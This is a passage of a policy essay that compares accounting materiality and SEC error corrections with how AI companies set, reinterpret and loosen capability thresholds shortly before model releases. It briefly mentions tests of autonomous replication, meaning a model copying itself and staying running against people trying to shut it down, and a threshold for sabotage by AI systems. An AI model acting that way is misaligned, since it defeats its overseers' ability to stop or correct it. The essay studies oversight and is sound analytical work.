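The acceleration of 1.97 that METR calculated from the private August report is only 1.5% below the cut-off of 2 in Anthropic's automated-research threshold. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR later made its own estimate from a combined index of benchmark scores and found that scores had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other choices of method gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and including other developers' models gave 1.4. The threshold also requires automation to be a plausible cause of much of the acceleration, and METR guessed that AI was responsible for perhaps 80% of it.

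At least two of the factors apply here. The measurement is very imprecise, and the choice of method determines whether the result is above or below 2. Under the two-step test, Anthropic would have lost the presumption and would have had to show that the true figure was below 2. It could hardly have done so with this evidence. METR's estimate came out in November, so Anthropic can't be blamed for not using it in August. But the company already had the numbers behind the 1.97 and had written privately that the true figure might be above 2.

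This case also shows a problem with the list. AI is improving quickly, so a company may see a sharp rise in scores with almost every new model. If one factor always applies, the presumption has no effect and the real cut-off is lower than the published one. To avoid this, the company would have to decide in advance how sharp a rise must be to count, which means choosing another number.

### Where the comparison fails

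Accountants know that investors and lenders use the accounts to make decisions, so they can ask what would change those decisions. Investors and lenders also chose to take a financial risk, and can spread it across many companies. Most of the people an AI-assisted attack might kill never read a safety report and have no decision to make about the model.

Anthropic's choice of a safety researcher as its reasonable reader is sensible, because others can read the reports on the public's behalf. But a researcher and a health minister might consider different things important. Brundage and colleagues argue that auditors should owe duties to AI users and the wider public as well as to the company. An auditor with those duties would still have to decide whose view of importance to adopt.

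Accountants also get much more feedback. Companies publish accounts every year and sometimes have to correct them, so Choudhary and colleagues could compare auditors' materiality levels with later corrections across thousands of audits. Severe AI harm is rare, so a bad threshold can look fine for a long time. Suppose a good set of thresholds leaves a 0.1% chance of disaster each year and a careless set leaves a 1% chance. The chance of avoiding disaster for ten years is about 99% with the good set and 90% with the careless one, so ten years without a disaster would be very weak evidence that the thresholds were good.

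A company can correct its accounts, and a court can order it to compensate investors, even if they rarely get everything back, but a pandemic can't be undone. AI companies should therefore act on weaker evidence when a model might help cause one. If extra safeguards cost $50 million and would prevent a $50 billion disaster, they are worth buying whenever the chance of that disaster is above 1 in 1,000. A company that waits until a model has probably crossed the threshold is demanding far too much evidence.

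Materiality also differs from a capability threshold in what it requires of a company. It mainly determines what the company has to disclose, and after disclosing a material lawsuit the company can carry on with its business. Reaching a capability threshold may require months of work on safeguards or a halt to development. Disclosure is usually much less of a burden, so it makes sense to set a lower threshold for disclosure than for action. A model that scores 10% below its cut-off may not need new safeguards, but outside researchers would still want to know the score.

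Google starts planning its response when a model reaches an alert threshold, but aims to share information with the authorities only if a model has reached a critical level and poses an "unmitigated and material risk to overall public safety". A government might have wanted that information several months earlier. Google does sometimes report near-misses in its model cards, as it did with Gemini 3.1 Pro.

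### Who can overrule the company

Judgment works in accounting partly because others can overrule the company. An auditor can refuse to give a clean opinion, and regulators and courts can act later. Outside reviewers of AI companies have much less power. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) disclosed in their METR report, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, that Anthropic had the right to veto its publication or redact any part of it. Anthropic made no redactions, and the reviewers did not change their conclusions. But a financial auditor whose client could veto the audit report would have little credibility.

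The terms have since improved. For the reviews that METR published in November, Anthropic could redact non-public information, but METR could disclose the redactions and whether any findings depended significantly on the redacted material. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that the company had started giving a METR team access similar to an employee's, and mentioned a White House accord in which companies pledged to work with independent auditors or evaluators. These arrangements give outsiders a much better view, but they still depend on agreements and pledges.

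Accounting is an imperfect model for AI. Brundage and colleagues note that audits have often failed to detect deliberate fraud. Before Enron collapsed in 2001, it paid its auditor, Arthur Andersen, about $25 million for auditing and $27 million for consulting, so the auditor had a lot to lose by upsetting its client. The United States created the PCAOB, which inspects auditors, only after scandals like this one.

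### Brighter lines or more judgment

The Frontier Model Forum argues for setting thresholds in advance, partly because this lets developers, regulators and the businesses that deploy AI models all prepare. Brundage and colleagues apply the same idea to individual tests by recommending pre-registration, a practice from science in which researchers write down their questions, measures and criteria for success before they see any results. This makes it harder to invent a justification afterwards.

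Weak enforcement strengthens the case for bright lines. An AI company judges its own model, often with a release date approaching, and few outsiders can see the evidence. A company that has promised to act when a model is "significantly" helpful can almost always defend its decision. A numerical threshold, such as 50%, at least lets employees and critics ask why the company didn't act at 52%.

Anthropic argues from experience for more judgment, because tests fixed in advance may miss new risks or be far stricter than the danger warrants. Its early testing method included specific figures, such as a sixfold safety buffer and 1% of computing power for getting the best performance out of a model. The company later replaced these with more general requirements, explaining that specific methods can become outdated and that the science of testing was too immature to determine how large a buffer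 should be. Compliance with such figures would be easy to check but might not ensure safety.

The Forum partly concedes this point, warning that capability thresholds alone can miss how people will use a system. The Supreme Court had a similar worry in *Matrixx*, where a rule based on statistical significance would have excluded evidence that doctors take seriously. Brundage and colleagues also want auditors to choose their own measures and widen their inquiries when they find something unexpected. Otherwise, a company could meet its commitments on paper while leaving serious risks unexamined.

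The two sides are partly talking about different decision-makers. Anthropic's argument supports flexibility for the company that built the model, whereas Brundage and colleagues want it for independent auditors. An auditor with no stake in the release can drop a bad test without raising much suspicion, but when the company drops the same test, outsiders can't easily tell whether the test was flawed or the result was inconvenient.

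Independent judgment would not be especially expensive. Brundage and colleagues estimate, very roughly, that a basic audit would cost $300,000 to $600,000, and that one giving reasonable assurance might cost $1 million or more. Finding enough qualified auditors may be harder, since many experts own shares in the companies they would audit. Until such auditors exist and can publish their findings without the company's permission, companies should rely more on cut-offs fixed in advance, and use their own judgment mainly to be more cautious than the cut-offs require.

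## What accounting shows about judging errors after the fact

Managers usually judge whether an accounting error is material when they already know how large it is and what correcting it will cost them. Suppose the furniture manufacturer discovers in March that last year's reported profit of $100 million was $7 million too high. If the error is material, the company has to warn investors not to rely on the published accounts. The share price may fall, shareholders may sue, and the finance director may have to repay part of a bonus. The finance director also helps write the argument about whether $7 million is material. An AI company that reinterprets a threshold after a test is in a similar position, but there is much more evidence from accounting of how people behave in it.

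The answer matters because US companies correct material and immaterial errors in different ways.

| Correction | When a company can use it | What investors see |
|---|---|---|
| Full restatement | The error is material to earlier years' accounts | A separate filing warns them not to rely on those accounts |
| Revision | The error is immaterial to each earlier year, but fixing it all at once would distort this year | The old figures change in the next report, with a footnote |
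| Catch-up adjustment | The error is immaterial to earlier years and to this one | This year's accounts absorb the whole correction |

Accountants call a full restatement a "Big R" and a revision a "little r". A company can also leave an error uncorrected if it is immaterial to every year's accounts.

### What managers told the SEC

When a company chooses a revision or a catch-up adjustment, the SEC sometimes writes to ask why it thought the error was immaterial. The letters, including the company's reply, become public after the review. *The Materiality of Accounting Errors* (Acito, Burks and Johnson, 2019) uses them to study how managers defend their judgments. The sample began with 2,748 errors that companies disclosed between 2009 and 2015 and treated as immaterial. The SEC had asked for explanations of 116, and 108 of those explanations were public. The researchers recorded every benchmark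 and argument in the letters and checked some of the claims against the companies' accounts.

In 76 of the 108 cases, managers compared the error with earnings. The largest effect they reported was at least 23.7% of earnings in half of these cases and at least 7.9% in three-quarters. Most of these errors were therefore well over the usual 5% threshold, but managers had judged all of them immaterial.

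This sample doesn't show how often managers judge errors of that size immaterial, because the SEC was more likely to ask about large or complicated errors, and the sample leaves out every company that admitted a material error and restated its accounts. In the wider database, catch-up adjustments exceeded 5% of earnings in 12.6% of the years that companies adjusted, and revisions, which change earlier years, did so in 25.9%. When the researchers removed years with break-even or unusually low earnings, the figures fell to 1.9% and 12.2%, so the rate for revisions went from about twice as high to about six times as high. Larger errors may be more likely to end up as revisions, which would explain some of the difference. But a partner at a large audit firm confirmed to the researchers that auditors are more lenient about past years, partly because the SEC wanted fewer formal restatements.

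Managers mostly disclosed the bad numbers and explained them away. Acito and colleagues checked whether managers had left the worst quarters and years out of their letters, and found that the omitted periods looked much like the included ones. In 47% of cases, managers argued that the error had little effect on the measures investors cared about. Albany International, for example, acknowledged that its error exceeded 10% of net income, but pointed out that it was less than 3% of an adjusted profit figure that the company preferred.

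In 31% of cases, managers argued that the benchmark was abnormally small. Viavi Solutions had an error of $1.5 million, or 5.7% of its annual loss, and argued that a one-off gain of $29 million had made the loss unusually small. Without the gain, the loss would have been $55.3 million and the error only 2.7% of it. Such an argument can be sound, and auditors use normalised profits for the same reason. But a manager who already knows that the error is 5.7% has a strong motive to look for an unusual item.

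To test these arguments, the researchers took 69 quarters and years that managers had described as abnormally low and compared each with the company's average over the previous three years. In 15 of them, the figure was equal to or above the average. Three of those 15 involved companies close to breaking even, where percentages mean little. Excluding them left 12 suspect claims, or 17% of the 69. When the researchers instead compared each period with the ones just before and after it, they counted 18 suspect claims, or 26%. The SEC challenged none of the 69 claims.

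The test is rough. A fast-growing company can have a bad year that still beats its three-year average, so some of the suspect claims may have been fair. But a year at 95% of the average would pass the test, though few people would call it abnormal.

The SEC questioned 17 of the 108 explanations further. In ten of these cases it only wanted more detail, and in seven it openly disagreed that the error was immaterial. It later accepted the company's view in four of the seven. The errors in the other three were 59%, 93% and 222% of the figures the SEC compared them with. Only one of these three companies filed the formal warning to investors. Another declined to file it and labelled its figures "revised" rather than "restated", and the SEC took no further action.

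Candid managers seem to have attracted more questions. In about 53% of the challenged letters, managers admitted that at least one of the SEC's nine qualitative factors counted against the company, compared with 13% of the others. There were too few challenges to be confident in this pattern, but if it held generally, it would give managers a reason to be less candid. Managers most often left out whether the company could measure the item precisely, which also tends to be the factor that makes an error harder to excuse.

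The SEC may have had good reasons for deferring to managers. According to Virginia Tech's *Andrew Acito Quoted in Wall Street Journal*, Acito suggested that frequent challenges could make managers too conservative and lead to unnecessary restatements. Most of the managers may also have been right. The letters can't show whether they were, because a company might have improved its reasoning after the SEC asked for it. Auditors normally require a written analysis when the company makes the decision, which makes it harder, but not impossible, for the company to revise its reasoning later.

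### One year's error or the accumulated total

An error that repeats every year can look small or large depending on how the company measures it. Suppose the manufacturer fails to write off $1 million of unsellable fabric each year for six years, and its materiality level is $5 million. Each year's profit is $1 million too high, but by the end of the sixth year, the stock on the balance sheet is $6 million too high.

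Accountants call the yearly measure the "rollover" method. It puts the error at $1 million every year, well below the materiality level. The "iron curtain" method measures the total error accumulated on the balance sheet, which reaches that level in the fifth year and exceeds it in the sixth.

Until 2006, a company could use either method alone. The SEC's *Staff Accounting Bulletin No. 108* (2006) describes companies that relied on the yearly figure until the accumulated error was so large that removing it would have distorted the current year's profit. Some then proposed leaving the error in the accounts permanently. The manufacturer could likewise have argued at first that $1 million was too small to correct, and later that $6 million was too large.

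The iron curtain method has a different weakness. If the manufacturer writes off all $6 million in the sixth year, its balance sheet will be right, so the method will show no error. But only $1 million of that cost belongs to the sixth year, so the year's profit will be $5 million too low.

The SEC staff told companies to use both methods and to correct the accounts if either one showed a material error. The manufacturer would therefore have to correct the $6 million error. If it also judged the $5 million distortion material, it would have to spread the correction over the earlier years, even though the error was immaterial in each of them. It could change those figures the next time it published them, without amending its old reports.

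Neither method is always stricter. Suppose a company records $11 million of sales too early at the end of one year and $5 million too early at the end of the next. The second year's revenue is missing $11 million and includes $5 million that doesn't belong there, so it is $6 million too low. But the balance sheet overstates what customers owe by only $5 million. Requiring both methods prevents managers from seeing the results first and then choosing the method that gives the smaller error.

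The staff let a company that had properly used one method start using both without restating its earlier accounts. The company could instead correct the accumulated errors in its opening balances, as long as it told investors the size of each error, how and when it arose, and that the company had previously considered it immaterial.

### Quiet corrections and executives' pay

Munter (2022) reports in *Assessing Materiality* that revisions, as opposed to full restatements, rose from about 35% of all restatements in 2005 to nearly 76% in 2020, while the total number of restatements fell every year from 2013. Some people credit better financial controls and audits. The 2006 bulletin may also have contributed, because it made companies revise earlier years for errors they might once have left uncorrected.

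Munter's staff at the SEC had another explanation for part of the trend, which was that some of the analyses they saw appeared biased towards finding an error immaterial. Munter listed the recovery of executives' pay among the possible sources of bias. Companies had argued that investors didn't use the figures in question, that another error had cancelled out the first, or that other companies had made the same mistake. Munter rejected all three arguments. Under the first, hardly any error would be material, because a company could call its own accounts irrelevant to investors.

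*Materiality Decisions and the Correction of Accounting Errors*, by Acito, Burks and Johnson, examined mistakes in accounting for leases. It found that the official materiality factors explained much of how companies corrected their errors, but that what other companies had already done also seemed to play a major role in managers' decisions.

The evidence on pay mostly concerns clawbacks, policies that let a company recover bonuses after it restates the results behind them. Rachel Thompson, an accounting professor, examined whether managers reported errors as revisions rather than restatements to avoid clawbacks. Her study, *Reporting misstatements as revisions*, found that 29% of revisions were suspect, meaning the error met at least one common test of materiality. Suspect revisions were 15% to 29% more likely when a restatement could have cost managers their pay. The effect was especially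 clear when companies could recover the money without showing misconduct.

A suspect revision may still be correct, because an error can meet one test of materiality without being material. *Do Firms Conceal Material Misstatements by Reporting Revisions Rather than Restatements?* (2019), Thompson's summary of an earlier version on the CLS Blue Sky Blog, put the suspect share at 45%, so the figure probably depends a good deal on the choice of sample and tests. Companies with clawback policies may also differ from other companies in ways that affect how they correct errors.

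An experiment can deal with that last problem better. Pyzoha asked finance executives to consider a restatement, proposed by their auditors, that would trigger a clawback. The experiment varied how much of the executives' pay depended on results. Posner describes a larger version with 112 senior finance officers and quotes Pyzoha's suggestion that executives may be "fighting restatements" to protect their pay.

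Executives may have had less reason to fear losing pay than this implies. *Where are the Clawbacks?* (Christensen, Gabrielsen and Peterson, 2020) found that companies almost never recovered executives' pay between 2004 and 2019, despite thousands of restatements. A finance director might still prefer to avoid any discussion of clawbacks.

Companies now have less discretion. Trotter (2025) explains in *Is the SEC Clawback Rule Unlawful?* that companies listed on the two main US exchanges must have a policy that meets an SEC rule on recovering pay, although he argues that the rule goes further than the statute allows. The SEC's final rule covers revisions as well as full restatements, so a manager can no longer protect a bonus simply by getting an error classified as a revision. Managers could still have a reason to argue for a catch-up adjustment, because that isn't a restatement at all.

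### Changing the materiality level during an audit

Auditors sometimes have to change the materiality level. They often set it before the year ends, using a profit forecast that can be wrong. The FRC requires auditors to revise the level if they learn something that would have led them to choose a different one at the start, such as a decision to sell a major part of the business. They must also record the change and the factors behind it. The PCAOB similarly requires auditors to reconsider the level if actual results differ significantly from the estimates they used.

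Suppose the manufacturer's auditor planned for a profit of $100 million and set materiality at $5 million, but actual profit is $70 million. Materiality, still 5% of profit, falls to $3.5 million. Performance materiality, which is 75% of materiality, falls from $3.75 million to about $2.6 million, and under the simplified formula the auditor has to test about 152 items of stock instead of 107. Some of the tests already done may not be thorough enough. The PCAOB's *AS 2810 ARM Amendment* (2017) makes clear that US auditors must also use the lower materiality level when they judge errors the company hasn't corrected.

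The PCAOB and FRC standards don't set out matching steps for a higher materiality level. Tests thorough enough to find errors of $5 million are also thorough enough for a level of $6 million, so in that respect the standards don't need such steps. The danger lies in how the auditor uses the higher level to judge errors already found.

Suppose profit instead comes in at $122 million, and the auditor has found $6 million of errors that overstate it, which the managers don't want to correct. The errors are material under the original level of $5 million. Raising the level to 5% of the new profit, or $6.1 million, would make them look immaterial. But the errors are included in that profit. Without them, profit would be $116 million and the level would be $5.8 million, which the errors still exceed.

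An auditor who lowers the materiality level usually has to do more work and have an awkward conversation with the client, so auditors have little reason to lower it without good cause. Raising the level can avoid both. The temptation to raise it is greatest when errors get close to the level, since that is when the PCAOB expects auditors to consider changing their plans. Google's provision for moving an alert threshold after a model has reached it creates a similar temptation.

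A higher materiality level can still be right. If the manufacturer has had an unexpectedly good year and the auditor has found only $500,000 of errors, raising the level changes no conclusion. The change is grounds for suspicion only if it reverses a result that the auditor or the client already knows.

### When hindsight is fair

Some facts about an error's importance appear only later. The PCAOB gives the example of a major new contract that draws investors' attention to one part of a business. The manufacturer's online shop might be too small to interest investors in October, but in January the company could sign a deal to sell through a large retailer's website and start reporting the shop's results separately. The same $1 million error in the shop's sales would then matter more.

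The share price reaction is also evidence that nobody has beforehand. In 17% of the cases Acito and colleagues studied, managers argued that the error had no effect on the price. Testing that argument can take more than a few days. In the early version of Thompson's study on the CLS Blue Sky Blog, suspect revisions looked no worse than other revisions over three days, but their share returns were significantly worse over the month of the announcement. A manager who cited a calm first few days may have described the price correctly but misjudged what investors would think after reading the footnote.

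Hindsight is less useful for deciding whether the company made an error. Under the US definition that Munter cites, misusing facts is an error only if those facts "existed at the time" the company prepared its accounts. Suppose the manufacturer sets aside $2 million for warranty repairs, and claims reach $8 million because the frames of a new sofa crack. If nobody could have known about the fault when the accounts were prepared, the $2 million was a reasonable estimate that turned out too low. If the factory already had test results showing cracked frames, the estimate was an error. The claims don't show which is true, but they give the auditor a good reason to ask for any test results.

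## How AI companies have changed their thresholds

Anthropic has published nine versions of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* since September 2023, and OpenAI and Google have both rewritten their frameworks. Some changes made a threshold clearer or added a new risk to a framework, while others removed a requirement days or weeks before a model would have had to meet it.

### Four kinds of change

Suppose a company promises stronger safeguards for any model that scores 50% on a test of laboratory skill. It would clarify the promise by adding that testers must give the model a search tool. It would correct the promise by choosing a better test after discovering that the current one measures skills an attacker doesn't need. It would loosen the promise by raising the required score to 60% because its newest model had reached 49%. It could also reinterpret the promise without changing the text,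 perhaps by deciding that a model has to score 50% twice.

These kinds of change overlap. A correction often loosens a requirement too, and a company has an incentive to call a loosening a correction. One way to tell them apart is to apply the old and new wording to the same model. The timing of the change matters little if the result is the same, but the company needs a much better reason for the change if only the new wording produces the result it wants.

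| Change | Old rule | New rule | Nearest model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, October 15, 2024 | Autonomous replication triggers stronger safeguards | It triggers more testing | Upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a week later |
| Anthropic, March 31, 2025 | Define the next safety level's tests by the time models reach the current level | Promise withdrawn | Claude Opus 4, seven weeks later |
| OpenAI, April 15, 2025 | Four risk levels, with persuasion as a tracked risk | Two levels, without persuasion | o3 and o4-mini, a day later |
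| Anthropic, May 14, 2025 | Security standard excludes "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders" | It excludes all sophisticated or state-compromised insiders | Claude Opus 4, eight days later |
| Google, September 2025 | "significantly assist" a low-resourced attacker | "additional expected harm at severe scale" | Gemini 2.5 Pro, earlier that year |
| Anthropic, February 24, 2026 | No training or release without adequate safeguards | Company plans, plus recommendations for the whole industry | Claude Opus 4.6, the same month |
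| Anthropic, April 2, 2026 | AI compresses two years of 2018–2024 progress into one | Double the pace expected without AI's help | Claude Mythos Preview, five days later |
| Anthropic, May 26, 2026 | "significantly help" make weapons far worse than COVID-19 | Replace a scarce specialist in making weapons at least as bad as COVID-19 | Claude Mythos 5, the next month |
| Anthropic, July 8, 2026 | Double the pace expected without AI's help | Also double the fastest pace seen without it | Mythos 5 and a stronger internal model |

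### A trigger becomes a checkpoint

Anthropic's first policy treated autonomous replication, an AI system's ability to copy itself and keep running without human help, as a reason to apply its third level of safeguards, ASL-3. In October 2024, Anthropic turned this threshold into a "checkpoint". A model that reaches it gets extra evaluation, and Anthropic speeds up its work on stronger safeguards but doesn't yet have to apply them.

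Anthropic said it had set the original threshold provisionally while it learned more about the threats. It no longer believed that these abilities, at the levels it had first considered, required ASL-3. This correction to its threat model is fairly convincing, because the tests used tasks that take an expert two to eight hours, and a model could complete programming tasks of that length without being able to keep itself running against people trying to shut it down.

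The order of events is less reassuring, because in 2024, before the amendment, a critic had already interpreted Anthropic as treating the threshold as only a warning line. If the critic was right, Anthropic reinterpreted the text before amending it to match.

Another change in the same update is easier to defend. Anthropic had promised a full round of tests every three months, and it finished the latest round three days late. It disclosed the delay and extended the interval to six months, explaining that the shorter one had led to rushed work. A three-day delay is too minor to need a policy change to excuse it, so there is little reason to doubt the explanation.

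### Two changes before Claude Opus 4

Claude Opus 4, released on May 22, 2025, was the first model that Anthropic protected with ASL-3 safeguards. The company had removed two requirements in the weeks before the release.

The first was Anthropic's promise to define the tests for each safety level by the time it developed models at the level below. This was meant to stop Anthropic from writing a test when it already had a model that might fail it. In March Anthropic dropped the promise as needlessly complex, because capability thresholds "do not naturally come grouped in discrete levels". It promised instead to reconsider all its thresholds whenever it upgraded its safeguards.

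A model can get much better at research without getting better at biology, but Anthropic could have dealt with this by promising to define the next test for each ability separately. Under the new promise, the company has to think again at the right moment, but it isn't required to have a test ready before it needs one. Anthropic loosened its promise about seven weeks before the old version would have mattered.

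The other change concerned the security standard that protects a model's weights from theft. The only insiders the standard had not covered as threats were the most sophisticated ones working for a foreign state. On May 14 Anthropic also excluded sophisticated insiders acting on their own and all insiders compromised by a state. Anthropic explained that the biological threat at this level comes from large numbers of people using an unguarded model, and that they are more likely to get one through a universal jailbreak, a prompt that defeats the safeguards on almost any topic, than through theft. It added that few employees would be capable of stealing a model. For automated research, it expected the danger to come from AI systems acting inside the company, which doesn't depend on theft.

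Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety nonprofit, objected that a company shouldn't lower a requirement at the last minute in order to meet it. The argument about large numbers of users also has a gap, because an employee who stole the weights could publish them, and then anyone could run the model without safeguards. One theft could therefore create the situation Anthropic was worried about, and the company couldn't recall the weights the way it could patch a jailbreak.

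The timing alone doesn't establish why Anthropic changed the standard. The dates fit the charge that Anthropic couldn't meet it, but they also fit the possibility that Anthropic first read the standard closely when it was about to apply it for the first time. No public document shows whether Opus 4's security would have passed the old version. Anthropic did, however, know roughly what its security could do when it chose the final wording.

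### The argument over version 3.0

The first page of version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy described it as a commitment "not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm" without measures that kept the risks acceptable. According to GovAI, Anthropic promised in 2023 to pause if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before a model reached the next level. It dropped the promise in February 2026.

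Anthropic argued that one company's pause could leave the world less safe if others carried on with weak protections. In earlier versions, it had always allowed for revision, and had warned that it might abandon key commitments if rivals didn't adopt similar ones. But many readers had understandably taken the promise as unconditional.

Anthropic still makes a smaller promise in an appendix. It will delay development if it has, or will soon have, a model that crosses the automated-research threshold, and it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one. The delay will last until Anthropic can make a strong argument that the catastrophic risk is contained, or no longer believes it has a significant lead. It will also delay development if every competitor with such a model can make a strong safety argument and Anthropic's own protections are worse than theirs.

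That second condition is hard to satisfy because a single competitor that can't make a strong safety argument releases Anthropic from the promise. Suppose four other companies could build such a model, and each independently has an 80% chance of being able to make that argument. The chance that all four can is 0.8⁴, or about 41%. Anthropic also needs strong evidence about each company, and admits that it will often lack the information to tell whether a condition applies.

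Conditional promises can still work better than unconditional ones. If every company promised to be as careful as the others, none would fall behind by being careful, whereas a company that pauses alone may only let a rival take the lead. But this requires other companies to make the same promise and let outsiders check it. Until they do, Anthropic has in practice used version 3.0 to replace a demanding promise with one it will rarely have to keep.

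Some parts of Anthropic's framework stayed the same or became stronger. GovAI, whose first reaction to the rewrite was negative, noted that Anthropic hadn't lowered its existing safeguards. Anthropic also began publishing a risk report every three to six months and a roadmap of safety goals. It publicly grades itself on these goals but describes them as "not hard commitments". In April it gave the Long-Term Benefit Trust the power to request outside reviews of the risk reports.

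The rewrite also removed the threshold for models that could automate the work of an entry-level researcher. Two weeks earlier, on February 10, Anthropic had determined that Claude Opus 4.6 did not cross that threshold, but that crossing it was becoming harder to rule out. The lowest remaining threshold for automated research covered models that could replace Anthropic's whole research staff or bring about a dramatic acceleration. Anthropic judged that Opus 4.6 was below this threshold too, and the model was not close to it.

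Anthropic had been working on the rewrite for about a year, so Opus 4.6 can't have been the original reason for it. The main duty attached to the old threshold, an analysis of the risks from a model with bad goals, is now part of every risk report. But when METR reviewed the February report, it found that Anthropic hadn't adequately supported its conclusion that the risk from automated research was low. METR wrote a second review after seeing Anthropic's planned changes.

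### Novel weapons

In May, Anthropic raised the amount of help a model must give to meet its threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons and lowered the severity of harm required. The April text covered models that could "significantly help" attackers, such as a moderately resourced team with expert support, make and use weapons with effects "far beyond" those of COVID-19. Under the May text, a model must substitute for scarce expertise well enough that a well-resourced team no longer needs to recruit one of the world's leading specialists, but the weapon only has to be about as harmful as COVID-19.

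Neither the April threshold nor the May one is stricter in every case. A model that could replace the specialist in a project to make a COVID-like virus would meet only the May threshold. A model that halved the time a team needed to design something far worse, but left the team dependent on its specialist, would probably meet only the April threshold.

On its policy page, Anthropic explained the new wording only by saying that it would "better track the threat model of concern". In *Anthropic Risk Report*, Mowshowitz, writing as thezvi, considers it reasonable to worry most about a model providing expertise that only a few specialists now have, but he objects to looking only at that scenario. For example, a large team might use a model to work through many more failed designs than it otherwise could, and succeed without getting advice as good as a specialist's.

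The change in wording mattered for the next model. In June, Anthropic judged that Claude Mythos 5 did not cross the new threshold, but thought that without safeguards it could "significantly uplift" well-resourced attackers. That is very close to the wording Anthropic had removed in May. Under the April threshold, Anthropic would have had much less room to conclude that Mythos 5 fell short, though it might still have done so if it decided that the resulting weapons could not be far worse than COVID-19.

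The change in wording had little visible effect on safeguards, since Anthropic applied its protections for novel weapons anyway, but it did affect what the company had to discuss in public. Anthropic recommends that the whole industry protect models past the threshold with security strong enough to stop well-resourced attackers, and its reports are supposed to address whether Anthropic meets that recommendation.

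Anthropic has been more open about revising an old finding. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, in its first risk report the company had overlooked the platforms where contractors rate a model's answers, which had the biological filters off. After discovering this, Anthropic changed its assessment of the risk in February from "very low" to "low", which an accountant would call a restatement.

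### What "double the rate of progress" means

In February 2026 Anthropic defined a dramatic acceleration of research as AI compressing two years of progress at the 2018–2024 pace into one year. Readers pointed out that this could mean doubling the speed at which AI improves or doubling the productivity of the people who improve it. In April Anthropic chose the first meaning.

The policy includes a worked example. Suppose that in a normal year a company trains its models with 3 times as much computing power as the year before, and its algorithms become 3 times as efficient. Its effective scale grows by a factor of 3 × 3 = 9. Two normal years produce a factor of 9 × 9 = 81, so doubling the rate of progress means an 81-fold gain in a single year. If the yearly gain rises from *G₀* to *G₁*, the pace has increased by a factor of

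log(*G₁*) ÷ log(*G₀*)

and log 81 ÷ log 9 is 2. Someone who doubled the yearly gain from 9 to 18 would have increased the pace by a factor of only about 1.3.

If computing power still grows by a factor of 3, algorithms have to improve by a factor of 27 to reach the total of 81. That is three normal years of algorithmic improvement in one. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, estimates on slightly different assumptions that algorithmic progress would have to be 2 to 3 times as fast as usual.

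Cotra, who works at METR, then estimates how much more work researchers would have to do. In her simple model, labour and computing power for experiments matter equally, so making algorithmic progress 3 times as fast takes 3² = 9 times as much labour. Good ideas also become harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones. She therefore suggests the necessary boost may now be about 10 times, though she stresses how uncertain this is. Anthropic's staff informally report a boost of about 12 times.

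Under the same model, if AI doubled researchers' productivity, algorithmic progress would speed up by a factor of √2, or about 1.4, and the overall pace in Anthropic's example by only about 1.2. The meaning Anthropic chose is therefore by far the harder test to meet. That meaning was also the more natural reading of the February text, so "clarification" is a fair description of that part of the change.

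The April amendment also replaced the fixed 2018–2024 baseline with the pace Anthropic would expect now if AI weren't contributing much to research. Anthropic presented the update as mostly a clarification, but acknowledged in its changelog that the new definition involved "some substantive changes".

### What the July text excludes

In July Anthropic added a second comparison. The pace now has to be double what the company would expect without much help from AI, and also double the fastest pace it has seen without such help over at least three generations of models.

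Suppose the fastest earlier gain was 9-fold a year, but researchers have used up the easy ideas and would now manage only 3-fold a year without AI. With AI, they still manage 9-fold. AI has therefore doubled the pace compared with a world without it (log 9 ÷ log 3 = 2), which satisfies the comparison in the April text. But the pace is no faster than the earlier peak, so it doesn't satisfy the new comparison.

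Anthropic said it wants the threshold to capture the start of dramatic recursive self-improvement, in which AI helps build better AI, which then helps even more. If AI is only making up for a slowdown, the most likely future may be continued steady progress. The July text excludes this case, as the February baseline of 2018–2024 did, so it partly restores the original meaning. The July test is still harder to meet than April's, and Anthropic also replaced the requirement that the trend "could lead" to greater acceleration with a requirement that this "seems likely".

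A company in the excluded situation would depend on AI for half its pace of progress. Anthropic warns in its prospectus, as Zinner quotes it, that it "may lose visibility across certain processes" as AI does more of its work. It could lose that visibility even if progress were no faster than before. Anthropic's separate threshold for sabotage by AI systems covers some of this danger, which makes the exclusion easier to accept.

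The timing looks bad. Anthropic amended the threshold on July 8, and its August risk report described its models as of July 15, when METR thought it plausible that they had already crossed it. The amendment excluded a steady pace, but that probably didn't keep the models below the threshold, because Anthropic's pace was rising quickly. The second comparison might have made a difference, but outsiders can't check this without the redacted figures. Mowshowitz, who is quick to criticise other changes, found the new wording harder to parse but fine.

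### A different answer from the same text

Anthropic announced in November that the threshold had been met, without having amended it again. In August it had emphasised that AI was speeding up progress by less than a factor of 2. In November it relied on what it expected from future models and on its overall rate of progress. Both grounds fit the threshold's wording, which since April had covered a doubling that Anthropic would "observe or expect".

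The change could reflect new evidence, a new emphasis on the word "expect", or both. Four days before Anthropic filed its determination, Cotra had concluded from METR's public report that the threshold had been crossed. But Anthropic redacted the forecasts for future models, so METR couldn't publish them and readers can't tell how much the evidence had changed since August. If Anthropic did reinterpret the threshold, the new reading is more cautious.

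The company also became more candid in its prospectus over two weeks. In the first version, on October 26, it warned that it might not notice a significant acceleration until afterwards. On November 2 it added that this had already happened. On November 10, according to Zinner, it announced that it had met the threshold and removed its statement that it had not designated any current model as exceeding that threshold.

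Yet Anthropic had stated a day earlier that its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not meet the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain". The statements are compatible because one is about a model and the other is about a trend, but they leave the consequences of meeting the threshold unclear. Unless the Long-Term Benefit Trust requests a review, Anthropic has to arrange one only for a heavily redacted report that covers a model past the threshold. The company can now say that it has met the threshold even if it has no such model. It told investors that it was still "evaluating the implications".

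### OpenAI's two levels and its clause on rivals

OpenAI's 2023 framework sorted models into low, medium, high and critical risk. OpenAI could release a model only if its risk was medium or lower with safeguards in place. In April 2025 OpenAI kept only the high and critical levels, saying this would tie each level to definite duties.

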